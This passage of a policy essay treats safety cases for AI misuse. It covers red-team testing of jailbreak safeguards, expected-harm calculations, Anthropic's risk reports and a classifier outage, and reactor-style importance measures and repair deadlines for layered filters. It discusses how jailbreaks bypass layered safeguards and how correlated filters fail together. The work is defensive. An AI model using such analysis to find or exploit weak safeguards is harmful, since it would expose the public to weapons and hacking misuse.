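The four parts of a safety case that Buhl and colleagues name apply to chatbots as well as bridges. For a chatbot that knows a great deal of biology, the *objective* might be to add less than a stated amount to the yearly risk of a large biological attack. The *argument* might be that a beginner would need the chatbot's help for months, that filters make this help slow to get, and that most beginners would give up. The *evidence* would include tests of the filters and experts' estimates of how long an attack takes to prepare. The *scope* might be ordinary customers using the chatbot on the developer's own servers.

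That scope excludes anyone who steals a copy of the model, and trusted customers for whom the developer has turned off the filters. The developer would need a new argument to cover those customers.

*After Mythos*, a policy article from the American advocacy group ARI, adds a list of assumptions and remaining uncertainties. The list is useful because a wrong assumption could undermine the chatbot's safety case even if every filter worked as designed. For example, beginners might turn out to need only a week of help.

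### When a developer can no longer say the model is harmless

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of argument. In an *inability* case, the developer argues that the model could not help anyone cause severe harm even without safeguards. This argument doesn't depend on any filter, because a jailbreak would unlock nothing dangerous. Once a model has dangerous abilities, the developer has to argue instead that safeguards keep those abilities away from people who would misuse them.

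Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows the company moving from the first argument to the second. In a trial, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, those using Claude Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42 per cent, and those using the more capable Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent. Anthropic left Sonnet 4 under basic protections because it thought that even full access would add little risk. It gave Opus 4 stronger protections, including classifiers, even though every participant's plan contained critical failures and the gain fell just short of the company's threshold.

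From then on, Anthropic's claim of safety depended on the classifiers. As models improve, fewer of them will qualify for an inability case, and safety cases will depend more on safeguards.

Inability cases can also become outdated. Shah and colleagues cite researchers who raised a model's score on a hacking benchmark by up to 20 times, partly by giving it software tools and letting it reason step by step. A developer that had tested the model without those aids would have underestimated its hacking ability.

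### A worked example

In May 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several partners published a detailed example of the second kind of argument, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025). It describes a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help someone cause large-scale harm in one particular way. The developer wants to show that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than an amount T of expected harm. The paper doesn't give T a value, but it could be a number of deaths a year or a sum of money.

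The attacker in the example is a *novice*, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. These limits exclude expert teams and governments, so the developer has to show separately that the assistant would not add much risk if they used it.

The imaginary developer uses six kinds of safeguard:

- The assistant refuses harmful requests.
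- Classifiers check both requests and answers.
- Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban.
- Staff ban persistent offenders and report the worst to the authorities.
- The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for a novice.
- Every 24 hours, it retrains the assistant and the classifiers on newly discovered jailbreaks.

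To test how well this works, the developer hires a *red team*, people whose job is to break the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask. Each tester tries to get the assistant to answer them, and the developer plots the number of successes against the hours spent. An answer scores 1 if it is as useful as one from the assistant without safeguards, and 0 if it is useless.

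Clymer and colleagues give the testers several advantages over a real novice. Testers can try the easiest requests first, and they learn the score of each answer they submit. They earn bonuses for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company, so they gain nothing by going easy on it. The developer does not ban testers during the main test, because bans would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks. Instead, it adds time to their totals based on another team's estimate of how long a banned user would take to regain access.

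### From hours of effort to expected harm

The developer now knows how much the safeguards slow people down, but not whether the delay would stop anyone. Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and makes two a day, which would take 30 days with an unprotected assistant. If the tests suggest that getting past the safeguards adds 50 days, the novice needs 80 days to reach the same chance of success, and some novices will give up before then.

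Clymer and colleagues turn this into a figure for risk. Leaving out the calculus, it is:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × harm per successful attempt × average chance of success

The average depends on how long different novices persist. The developer calculates the expected harm with the protected assistant and subtracts the expected harm if the assistant did not exist. The difference is the assistant's *uplift*, which the developer compares with T.

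In full, the expected harm is R = aD∫p(t)f(t)dt. Here a is the number of attempts, D is the harm per success, p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how long novices keep trying. The safeguards change p(t) through the rule p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q), where r is the number of requests, Q is the number made per day and E(r) is the extra time needed to get them answered. In the example above, r/Q is 30 days and E(r) is 50. (For the case with no assistant, the paper prints the unprotected assistant's curve, apparently by mistake, since its definitions call for a separate one.)

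As an invented example, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year and each success would kill 1,000 people. If 0.1 per cent of attempts succeed without the assistant, the expected toll is 20 deaths a year, mostly from the small chance of a very bad year. An assistant without safeguards that raises the success rate to 1 per cent raises the expected toll to 200. If safeguards cut the rate to 0.15 per cent, the expected toll is 30 and the uplift is 10, so the developer could release the assistant if T were 15 but not if it were 5.

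The formula can also account for the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. A vaccine programme that halved the deaths from a successful attack would halve every figure in the example, however weak the filters were. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which summarises the example, lists such resilience as another way to justify a release.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, and admit that some of its assumptions are false. Their remedy is to choose inputs that overstate the risk. But they warn that a developer who does this too often may "cry wolf" and burden companies for no benefit. The calculation itself would then lead to overreach, before any safeguard had failed.

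### Three ways for the estimate to fail after release

The imaginary developer follows three policies. It releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T, it keeps the red team working afterwards, and it corrects any dangerous deployment within one month. To correct one, it might strengthen a safeguard or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that the developer couldn't fix. Risk began to rise quickly but took three months to pass T, because novices needed time to complete their attempts. With those figures, the developer would have time to restrict access. Both numbers are only illustrative, since they call the month arbitrary and the three months depend on their example inputs.

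The result depends first on how long it takes to find a bypass. A red team is small, but after release anyone can look for bypasses.

Expected harm also depends on how many people can use the jailbreak. The simulation assumes that a jailbreak does not change the number of attempts. That may be true of a secret jailbreak, but one that spreads on social media could lead to attempts by people who otherwise wouldn't have tried. If the number of attempts doubled, so would the expected harm.

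The developer's speed matters just as much. In the outline of the case, its one-month deadline starts when it identifies the rising risk. If the developer takes more than two of the three months to notice the jailbreak, it will be too late even if it meets that deadline.

Some harms could happen in less than a month. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to justify where a few answers could cause significant harm, and they leave fast-moving threats to future work. The approach therefore suits biology, where an attack may take months to prepare, better than hacking, where someone can use a working exploit the same day. This partly supports officials who wanted to act quickly on Fable 5, but only if the reported bypass let users get serious help with hacking.

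### What one figure hides

A single risk figure does not show how much it depends on any one safeguard. Two systems could both have the invented uplift of 10 deaths a year, and pass the same threshold, yet rely on their classifiers to very different degrees. Switching off the classifiers might raise the figure to only 12 in the first system, because bans and identity checks would still stop most novices, but to 170 in the second.

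In the fuller version of their safety case, Clymer and colleagues divide the main claim into smaller ones and test account bans separately, which helps. But their main test still combines refusal, classifiers and daily retraining. The developer could repeat that test with each of these three switched off in turn. The importance measures that engineers use for reactors are based on the same idea.

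### What a failed search can show

A red team's failure to find a bypass doesn't prove that none exists. Shah and colleagues point to image-recognition systems, which an attacker with full access can still fool easily after a decade of research and more than 9,000 papers. For text, it is unclear how to check that a model is fully resistant.

Testers in the bug bounty for Fable 5 found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, but a result like this can rule out only a little. If testers of that skill found one every 333 hours on average, they would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding none in 1,000 hours, so the result doesn't firmly exclude that rate. At the same rate, 1,000 equally skilled people who each spent three hours on the problem would find about nine on average. Real testers differ in skill and copy each other's methods, so these estimates are only rough.

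Clymer and colleagues can reply that their argument requires only that novices would need at least as much effort as the red team did, not that the safeguard be perfect. This standard is more reasonable, but it holds only while the red team remains better than novices at bypassing the safeguard, including after someone publishes a shortcut.

A test that finds vulnerabilities is easier to interpret than one that finds none. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports how well AI systems resist widely accessible jailbreaks in areas such as hacking and biological weapons. Some systems resisted the kinds FAR.AI tried, while others had many vulnerabilities, and several leading models missed FAR.AI's minimum standard. A developer whose model fails such a test can't honestly claim that a novice would need months to get past the safeguards.

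### The Nimrod and the danger of paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, written mainly by its manufacturer, BAE Systems. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed key dangers. BAE had left about 40 per cent of the hazards unresolved. Many people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to complete.

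A safety case is vulnerable to this because its author usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. Haddon-Cave suggested renaming it a "risk case" to encourage authors to look for danger. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed risk cases and rejected them. Some AI researchers have since proposed using them alongside safety cases.

AI researchers have raised similar worries. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout a system's life, and that Greenblatt's complaint applies to badly made ones. They describe good practice fairly, but the Nimrod safety case was badly made even though its industry already knew what good practice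 was.

### Borrowing the name but not the method

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue more broadly that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in aviation and nuclear power, but leave out much of what those industries do. Aircraft engineers base the case for an engine's safety on decisions made throughout its design, as well as on tests such as firing birds at it. AI safety cases mostly concern the moment of release, when a developer tests a finished model and argues that the results are acceptable.

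They recommend that a developer start the safety case before training, keep a log of hazards and update the case until it retires the model. A developer that starts this early might, for example, leave material on dangerous pathogens out of the training data. They also found a published AI safety case that attached evidence directly to a claim that the system posed no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without explaining why the evidence supported the claim.

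British safety regulation also differs in when a company may stop reducing a risk. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means the company must keep reducing it until the cost of further improvement is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under a fixed threshold like T, a developer whose risk is just below the threshold could ignore a cheap repair. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to make worthwhile improvements anyway, but their three policies don't require it. The British rule also gives a company grounds to resist a very costly restriction that would barely reduce the risk.

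The critique only partly applies to the AISI example. Clymer and colleagues plan for continuous testing and repair after release, but they start with a model that is already dangerous and say little about how its developer trained it. This omission is partly excusable because nobody knows how to train a model that can't be jailbroken, and Moonshot's attempt to remove hacking knowledge cancelled only a small part of its new model's improvement. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of safety engineering's numerical methods may not work for AI, and their own sample case is too basic to show that established practice would estimate the risk better. Their strongest point is that decisions made before training can sometimes remove a danger that a filter can only limit.

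### What Anthropic published in 2026

Anthropic's February report comes close to a real safety case for misuse. The company argued that its models' contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". Unlike Clymer and colleagues, it did not calculate expected harm or set a numerical threshold.

Much of the argument depends on how long misuse would take. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. At that rate, a project that needed help on 30 separate days would take at least 150 to 300 days. But someone could get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without further help. Anthropic thought this was less likely to work, but admitted it could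 not be confident.

By February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had become publicly available since it upgraded its classifiers in May 2025. It offered up to $45,000 for each new one, which is more than Clymer's novice can spend. That gives a finder a good reason to sell to Anthropic, although a criminal could sell the same jailbreak to several buyers. But Anthropic took longer than it had hoped to fix the jailbreaks that testers found privately.

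If a safeguard fails, the response depends on how widely known the jailbreak is, how useful the answers it produces are, what a repair would require and how much that repair would disrupt honest users. Anthropic says it would consider "costly remediations" if jailbreaks became far more common than it expected. It sets no deadline like the one-month limit in the AISI example and does not say which failures would lead it to restrict access, so it would have to decide both during the emergency.

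Anthropic's February argument drew some support from limited tests in which jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse. In May, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this effect shrinks as models become more capable, and they advised developers not to rely on it in safety cases.

A larger problem emerged in August with Anthropic's next risk report. The company's biological-weapons classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors help train its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. In February, about nine months into the gap, Anthropic had written that a classifier outage would be worse than a universal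 jailbreak and that it expected such events to be rare.

Anthropic had not switched on the classifiers, so nobody had to break them. Clymer and colleagues include a claim that safeguards will stay in place, and support it partly by saying that no outsider seems likely to be willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's mistake shows that this claim needs better evidence, such as regular checks on every route into the model. The company already ran such checks across several cloud services, but evidently not on the contractor platforms.

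According to a news report carried by Webull, Anthropic fixed the gap and found no evidence of misuse, but acknowledged that similar gaps might exist elsewhere. It now rates the risk as low rather than very low.

Anthropic's risk reports also don't assess hacking, the subject of the Fable 5 dispute, as a separate risk. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the August report has no chapter or formal rating for hacking, although hacking incidents influenced much of the rest. Anthropic had published tests of Fable 5's hacking safeguards at launch. But the public had no equivalent argument connecting those results to a level of risk, and no statement of how serious a bypass would have to be for the company to withdraw the model.

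Outside reviewers might have noticed some of these weaknesses. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, to request an external review of a risk report. The trust did not request one for the August report, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Thezvi praised the company for disclosing so much, but complained that in several places it conceded an objection and then left its conclusion unchanged.

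## Measuring how much rests on each safeguard

A safety case can list every layer of protection without showing which ones its conclusion depends on. Nuclear engineers have the same problem with the many valves, pumps and generators in a reactor, and they rank these parts using numbers called *importance measures*.

The numbers come from a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model of how accidents could happen and how often. Engineers look for combinations of failures that are just enough to damage the reactor core, and estimate how likely each one is. An example in the NRC's glossary of risk terms is the loss of power from the grid and the failure of every emergency diesel generator. The electric cooling pumps don't have to break as well, because they stop without power.

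### Three importance measures

*Risk achievement worth* (RAW) is the factor by which risk rises if a part fails:

RAW = risk with the part failed ÷ normal risk

If a part has a risk achievement worth (RAW) of 3, losing it triples the risk. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) defined the measure for the US nuclear regulator, to show which parts are most important to keep working.

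*Birnbaum importance*, which the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, is a difference instead of a ratio:

Birnbaum importance = risk with the part failed − risk with the part working perfectly

It is also the rate at which total risk rises as the part becomes less reliable. Haugen and Rausand, in *Importance of Basic Events*, write it as ∂Q/∂q, where Q is the probability of the accident and q is the probability that the part fails.

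*Fussell-Vesely importance* (F-V) is roughly the share of normal risk that involves the part's failure:

F-V = (normal risk − risk with the part working perfectly) ÷ normal risk

If a part has an F-V of 0.3, making it perfectly reliable would remove about 30 per cent of the risk. Engineers can therefore use F-V to decide which parts to improve and RAW to decide which to protect.

US practice uses cut-offs to decide which reactor parts need the strictest treatment. A draft guideline from NEI, the American nuclear industry's trade association, flags a part if its F-V is above 0.005 or its RAW is above 2. It also flags a group of parts that could fail together for a shared reason if losing the whole group would multiply the risk by more than 20. In the guideline's example, losing one valve multiplies the risk by only 1.7, but losing it along with two similar valves multiplies the risk by 54.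 An engineer who calculated RAW for one valve at a time would have thought each of them unimportant.

These cut-offs suit reactors, where the normal risk is so low that doubling it may still leave it small. Even there, they are partly convention. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the regulator's expert advisers, called the definition of importance somewhat arbitrary. Different plants used different cut-offs, and nobody knew how the choice affected the chance of core damage.

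### An illustrative chatbot with three layers

Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards against dangerous requests. A filter on requests misses 1 per cent of attempts, a filter on answers misses 20 per cent, and staff who monitor accounts miss 50 per cent. These figures are invented. An attempt succeeds only if it gets past all three safeguards, so if they fail independently, the chance of success is:

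0.01 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

With the request filter's miss rate set to 100 per cent, the calculation gives 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.1, or 100 successes in 1,000. Losing the request filter therefore multiplies the risk by 100, which is its RAW. Losing the answer filter multiplies the risk by 5, and losing the monitoring multiplies it by 2.

Which safeguards are load-bearing depends on the developer's claim. If the claim is that fewer than 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed, only the request filter is load-bearing, because the claim would still hold if either of the other two safeguards were removed. The answer filter is also load-bearing if the claim is that fewer than 4 in 1,000 succeed.

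RAW can mislead when a safeguard gets weaker. If the request filter deteriorates and misses 10 per cent of attempts, normal risk rises to 10 in 1,000 and the filter's RAW falls from 100 to 10. The protection behind the filter is the same, but the lower RAW may make the chatbot seem to depend on the filter less. The filter's Birnbaum importance stays at 0.1 because it depends only on the other safeguards. Haugen and Rausand say this may count as a weakness of the measure, since it ignores how likely a part is to fail. But it is an advantage when trying to distinguish a weak safeguard from one the system relies on heavily.

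Every successful attempt on this chatbot has to get past all three layers, so F-V is 1 for each layer and doesn't help compare them. It becomes useful when there is more than one way in. Suppose another 3 attempts in 1,000 succeed through a platform where the developer forgot to switch on any safeguards. Total risk is then 4 in 1,000. A perfect request filter would remove only a quarter of that risk, and closing the unprotected platform would remove the rest.

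All three measures require working out the risk with and without a safeguard. The safeguard's score when tested alone is a poor substitute for this comparison. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested a set of written rules and several AI judges that check AI agents' actions, such as deleting a database. Adding more rules cut the share of dangerous actions that the rules missed from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent. But the rules combined with any three judges caught no more than before, because the judges were already catching the actions that the new rules caught.

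### When layers fail together

The figure of 1 in 1,000 depends on the layers failing independently. If whatever gets past the request filter also gets past the answer filter 80 per cent of the time, the chance of success is 0.01 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.004, or 4 in 1,000. That is four times the risk, even though each filter is as accurate as before.

| Successes per 1,000 attempts | Independent failures | Filters that often fail together |
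|---|---|---|
| All three layers working | 1 | 4 |
| Request filter lost | 100 (RAW 100) | 100 (RAW 25) |
| Answer filter lost | 5 (RAW 5) | 5 (RAW 1.25) |
| Monitoring lost | 2 (RAW 2) | 8 (RAW 2) |

Losing the answer filter now raises the risk only from 4 to 5, so the filter reduces risk by only 20 per cent. A developer who assumed the safeguards were independent would think it reduced risk by 80 per cent.

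Engineers have several models for common-cause failures. The simplest uses a *beta factor*, which is the share of a part's failures that come from a cause affecting all the similar parts at once:

beta = rate of failures from a shared cause ÷ rate of all failures

Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails to start 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, both will fail 1 time in 10,000. But suppose 10 per cent of each generator's failures have a shared cause, such as contaminated fuel, that stops both (a beta of 10 per cent). Shared causes then stop both generators 10 times in 10,000, and separate faults add slightly less than one more. The hospital loses all its backup power about 11 times as often as it would if the failures were independent. According to Rausand's *Common Cause Failures*, a checklist of about 40 questions in the engineering standard IEC 61508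 gives a beta of between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors.

The beta factor assumes that a shared cause disables every similar part or none of them. US reactor models mostly use more detailed methods, such as *alpha factors*, which are the shares of failures that involve exactly one part, two parts, and so on. If 95 of 100 failures in a set of three pumps involved one pump, 4 involved two and 1 involved all three, the alpha factors would be 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01.

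These models need records of past failures, which are scarce even for reactors. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, report that recorded common-cause failures at US plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The decline is good for safety but makes the estimates harder. Developers of AI safeguards have a much shorter history of failures, and they change their systems far more often.

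Even without good data, analysts can look for likely shared causes of failure. Rausand's advice amounts to looking for similarities between safeguards, such as the same design, software, staff, procedures or location. AI filters built on similar models may fail together, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often make the same mistakes, especially when they share a developer or architecture.

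Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, applied a similar approach to seven techniques meant to make AI systems behave as intended. They listed seven conditions that might defeat a technique, considered which techniques each condition would affect, and tentatively concluded that many of the weaknesses were shared.

A developer who doesn't know how much the failures overlap can still give a range. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the standard result from probability theory that two checkers can't both miss something more often than the better one does. The same limit applies to three layers. The chatbot's request filter misses 1 per cent of attempts, so no more than 10 in 1,000 can succeed, however much the failures overlap. The developer could therefore estimate that between 1 and 10 in 1,000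 succeed, leaving aside the unlikely possibility that the layers tend to miss different attempts.

### Planning around assumptions

Often there are no probabilities reliable enough to multiply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to AI disaster scenarios, or even for comparing how important the scenarios are. Two methods from other fields can show what an argument depends on without using probabilities.

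The research organisation RAND developed *assumption-based planning* for the US Army, and the RAND mathematician James Dewar described it in a 2002 book of that name. Planners first list the assumptions behind a plan. Dewar calls an assumption load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly if the assumption proved false, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false during the plan's life.

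Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable need the most attention. For each one, planners choose warning signs that it is starting to fail, look for ways to keep it true, and prepare hedges, which are measures that would help if it failed anyway.

DNA screening, for example, assumes that someone who wants to build a dangerous virus has to order the DNA from a company. The assumption is load-bearing because a company can't check an order it never receives. It is also vulnerable because laboratories can print their own DNA on benchtop machines. Rising sales of machines with no built-in screening would be a warning sign. The new US controls on such machines help keep the assumption true, and vaccines are a hedge in case it fails.

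The method can't help with an assumption that nobody thinks to write down. Japan's overconfident nuclear operators might well have left the height of the sea wall at Fukushima off their list. One remedy is to ask outsiders, especially people who would like the plan to fail, to help with the list.

### Recording reasons for doubt

A *defeater* is a recorded reason why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. In *eliminative argumentation*, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, people become more confident in a claim by finding defeaters and ruling them out. This gives people writing a safety case a reason to look for problems, which those who wrote the Nimrod safety case lacked.

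Suppose a developer claims that a novice would need months to get past its chatbot's filters, and cites tests by a red team. Three kinds of defeater could apply:

- The claim may be false. Someone may already be selling a jailbreak that a novice can afford.
- The evidence may be poor. The testers may have been less skilled than the developer thought.
- The evidence may be sound but not support the claim. The testers may have worked on the main website, while the filters were switched off somewhere else.

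Anthropic found a gap of this last kind on the platforms its contractors used. If its February risk report had listed the defeater "the filters may not run on every route into the model", someone would have had to check every route before ruling it out.

*Assurance 2.0*, an approach to safety cases by the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, also relies on defeaters. These stay on record after they are answered, so a later reviewer can see each doubt and why it was dismissed. An author who can't rule out a doubt has to state it and explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

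Defeaters also make it easier to test which safeguards a safety case depends on, because an analyst can assume that a defeater is true and cross out every claim that required it to be false. Counting defeaters is much less informative, because an author can rule out nine trivial doubts and leave a serious one open.

### Attackers are not random faults

The main objection to borrowing from reactor engineering is that its figures describe parts that fail by chance, whereas an adversary can look for the weakest safeguard and tell others how to defeat it. The NRC's definition of human error excludes "malevolent behavior". Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, despite efforts to combine them.

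Attackers share methods that work and move to platforms with weaker protection. If 1,000 people each make one attempt on the illustrative chatbot, about one of them should succeed. If that person publishes the method, most of the next 1,000 attempts may succeed too, and the original estimate of 1 in 1,000 will no longer hold. The estimate will also fail if people learn about the unprotected platform, because they will go there instead of trying to beat the filters.

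Yang's study used a fixed set of actions and no attacker who adapted to the checks. Yang warns developers not to treat its figures as evidence of protection against someone who seeks out the cases that every layer misses. Even without such an attacker, the rules missed 53 per cent of dangerous actions in an area they did not target, compared with about 13 per cent overall.

The objection is right about precise figures. A developer who says that 1 attempt in 1,000 will succeed is describing past tests and has little basis for expecting the same rate next month. But some uses of the figures don't require precision.

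A ranking of safeguards can still be useful if it stays the same under very different assumptions. In the chatbot example, losing the request filter does the most damage whether or not the two filters tend to fail together. The answer filter matters more than monitoring if failures are independent, but less if they overlap, so the order of those two is unreliable. NEI's guideline includes a similar check, repeating the calculation with high and low estimates for human error and common-cause failures, which can reveal parts that look unimportant under one set of assumptions but matter under another.

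Ranges also remain useful if people revise them when circumstances change. The upper limit of 10 successes in 1,000 holds only while the request filter misses no more than 1 per cent of attempts, so the old range no longer applies once a reliable bypass is public.

In the most useful analysis, the analyst works out what would happen if a safeguard failed today. The analyst sets its chance of failure to 100 per cent and so doesn't have to guess how skilled or persistent attackers are. NEI's guideline has a version for fires that doesn't require accident probabilities. Engineers assume that a part won't work and check whether a fire they had dismissed as minor would then need attention. If so, the part is important. Bridge engineers do much the same when they assume that a girder has broken.

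The analyst has to specify how the safeguard failed. If a technical fault switches off the chatbot's request filter, ordinary attempts still face the answer filter and the monitoring, and 100 in 1,000 succeed. If everyone instead uses a published method that beats the request filter and also beats the answer filter 80 per cent of the time, 400 in 1,000 succeed. A deliberate bypass can therefore be much worse than an outage, and a developer that has tested only outages will underestimate how much depends on the request filter.

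### What to record for each safeguard

A safety case could include four entries for each safeguard. For the request filter in the example, they might be:

- *What depends on it*: the claim that fewer than 10 attempts in 1,000 succeed, and therefore the decision to let the public use the chatbot.
- *How it could fail*: someone finds a bypass, a technical fault switches the filter off, or the developer opens a new route without it. Each cause has a note on which other safeguards it might also defeat.
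- *What remains if it fails*: the answer filter and account monitoring, which would let through about 100 attempts in 1,000 after an outage and perhaps 400 after a published bypass.
- *How anyone would notice*: continuous testing and rewards for reporting jailbreaks, which the AI Security Institute's example also uses, together with automatic checks that the filter is running on every route. The entry gives the longest time a failure could go unnoticed.

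The entry on what protection remains would have been especially useful in June 2026, when officials needed to know how much harm Fable 5's other layers would prevent if the classifiers failed. An answer written before the launch would have been more credible than one written during the dispute, and the government could have tested it. The entry on noticing a failure might have shortened the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

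A developer can't publish all of this, because details of how a safeguard could fail would help attackers. It could publish what depends on each safeguard and which protections would remain if that safeguard failed, and show the rest to government testers or outside reviewers. Reviewers should also be able to repeat some tests with a safeguard switched off, since a developer has a reason to understate how much depends on it.

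Each entry also needs a date and someone responsible for updating it, because removing one safeguard can make another load-bearing. Suppose the chatbot's developer stops monitoring accounts. Losing the answer filter would then let through 10 attempts in 1,000 instead of 5, and the claim that fewer than 10 succeed would no longer hold.

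## Agreeing on the response before the failure

A developer that knows what protection remains when a filter fails still has to decide what to do next. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government tried to decide this in a day while disagreeing about how serious the failure was. Nuclear plants and airlines decide most such questions years ahead, when no particular plant or flight depends on the answer.

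### Seventy-two hours to repair a generator

Every US reactor's licence includes technical specifications, which list the equipment the reactor needs and what operators must do when some of it stops working. Plants adapt these specifications from templates such as the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse reactors. Under NRC guidance (1986), operators must generally restore the equipment within a fixed time or put the plant into a condition that doesn't require it, usually by shutting down.

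Most safety systems come in duplicate so that the plant can survive any single failure. When one copy is out of service, the plant is still protected, but another failure could leave it unprotected. The deadline limits how long the plant can run without a spare.

Specifications published by the NRC give a plant with four emergency diesel generators 72 hours to repair one that is out of service. Meanwhile, operators have to keep testing the others. If they miss the deadline, they have 12 hours to stop the reactor and another 24 to cool it down.

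At another plant the limit is seven days, but operators must rule out a common-cause failure or test the other generator within the first 24 hours, according to a second set of NRC specifications. A temporary note allows 14 days if the generator is out only because staff are cleaning its fuel tank and a smaller tank beside it holds enough fuel. Operators get longer because they know the cause and know it won't affect the other generator.

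If both of a plant's generators are out, operators may have only two hours before they must begin shutting down. The NRC explains that they don't have to shut down at once because a sudden shutdown could destabilise the electricity grid and leave the plant with no power at all. Responding to a failure can itself be dangerous, so the deadline allows for the risk of shutting down as well as the risk of continuing to run without the generators.

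A simple calculation shows how limits as different as two hours and 72 hours can be consistent:

added risk = (yearly risk with the equipment out − normal yearly risk) × years out

As an invented example, suppose a reactor's normal chance of core damage is 1 in 100,000 a year, rising to 5 in 100,000 with one generator out and 100 in 100,000 with both out. Running for 72 hours without one generator adds a risk of about 1 in 3 million. Running for two hours without both adds slightly less, about 1 in 4.4 million. Engineers set the original limits largely by judgement, but the NRC now considers calculations like these when a plant asks for more time.

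The same reasoning could set a deadline for repairing an AI model's filter. Unlike a broken generator, a broken filter can become more dangerous when people hear about it, because a jailbreak can spread within hours. The deadline would therefore have to shorten as soon as the jailbreak became public.

### From a colour to a level of oversight

The NRC also grades the failures its inspectors find as green, white, yellow or red. For most reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the failure raised the yearly chance of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million is green, up to 1 in 100,000 is white, up to 1 in 10,000 is yellow, and anything higher is red. A published table, the action matrix, then gives one of five levels of oversight, from routine inspection to a ban on operating.

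In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama found that a valve in an emergency cooling system would not open. The NRC concluded that the valve had probably been useless for more than a year, and in May 2011 it issued a red finding. The owner could dispute the colour, but the NRC made the decision. One red finding was enough to put the reactor in the fourth column, which meant a long inspection of its equipment, procedures and management. The NRC's rules already set out this response, so nobody had to devise a punishment or remedy after the failure.

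### Flying with a broken part

Airliners often fly with some equipment out of order. For each type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration approves a master list that sets out which equipment may be out of service, for how long and under what conditions. Each airline then writes its own minimum equipment list, which must be at least as strict as the master list.

On many Boeing 737s, for example, an airline may fly with one of the two air-conditioning packs out of service. The packs also supply the air that pressurises the cabin, so the aircraft must stay at or below 25,000 feet, where passengers would be in less danger if the other pack failed too. The airline normally has ten days to repair the pack. Flying lower burns more fuel but is a much smaller burden than grounding the aircraft.

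A captain has the discretion to be more careful than the list and refuse an aircraft it allows, but may not accept one it forbids.

### Anthropic's draft scale

In June, nobody had an agreed way to grade a jailbreak, let alone a list of responses. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, developed with help from its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only hacking and has five levels:

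- CJS-0: none, or "informational"
- CJS-1: low
- CJS-2: medium
- CJS-3: high
- CJS-4: critical

Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below, much as each NRC colour covers risks ten times larger than the last. Whoever grades a jailbreak scores it on four axes:

- *Capability gain* is how far the technique takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for expert-level results, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses them. The score falls if the model gives many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones.
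- *Breadth* is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
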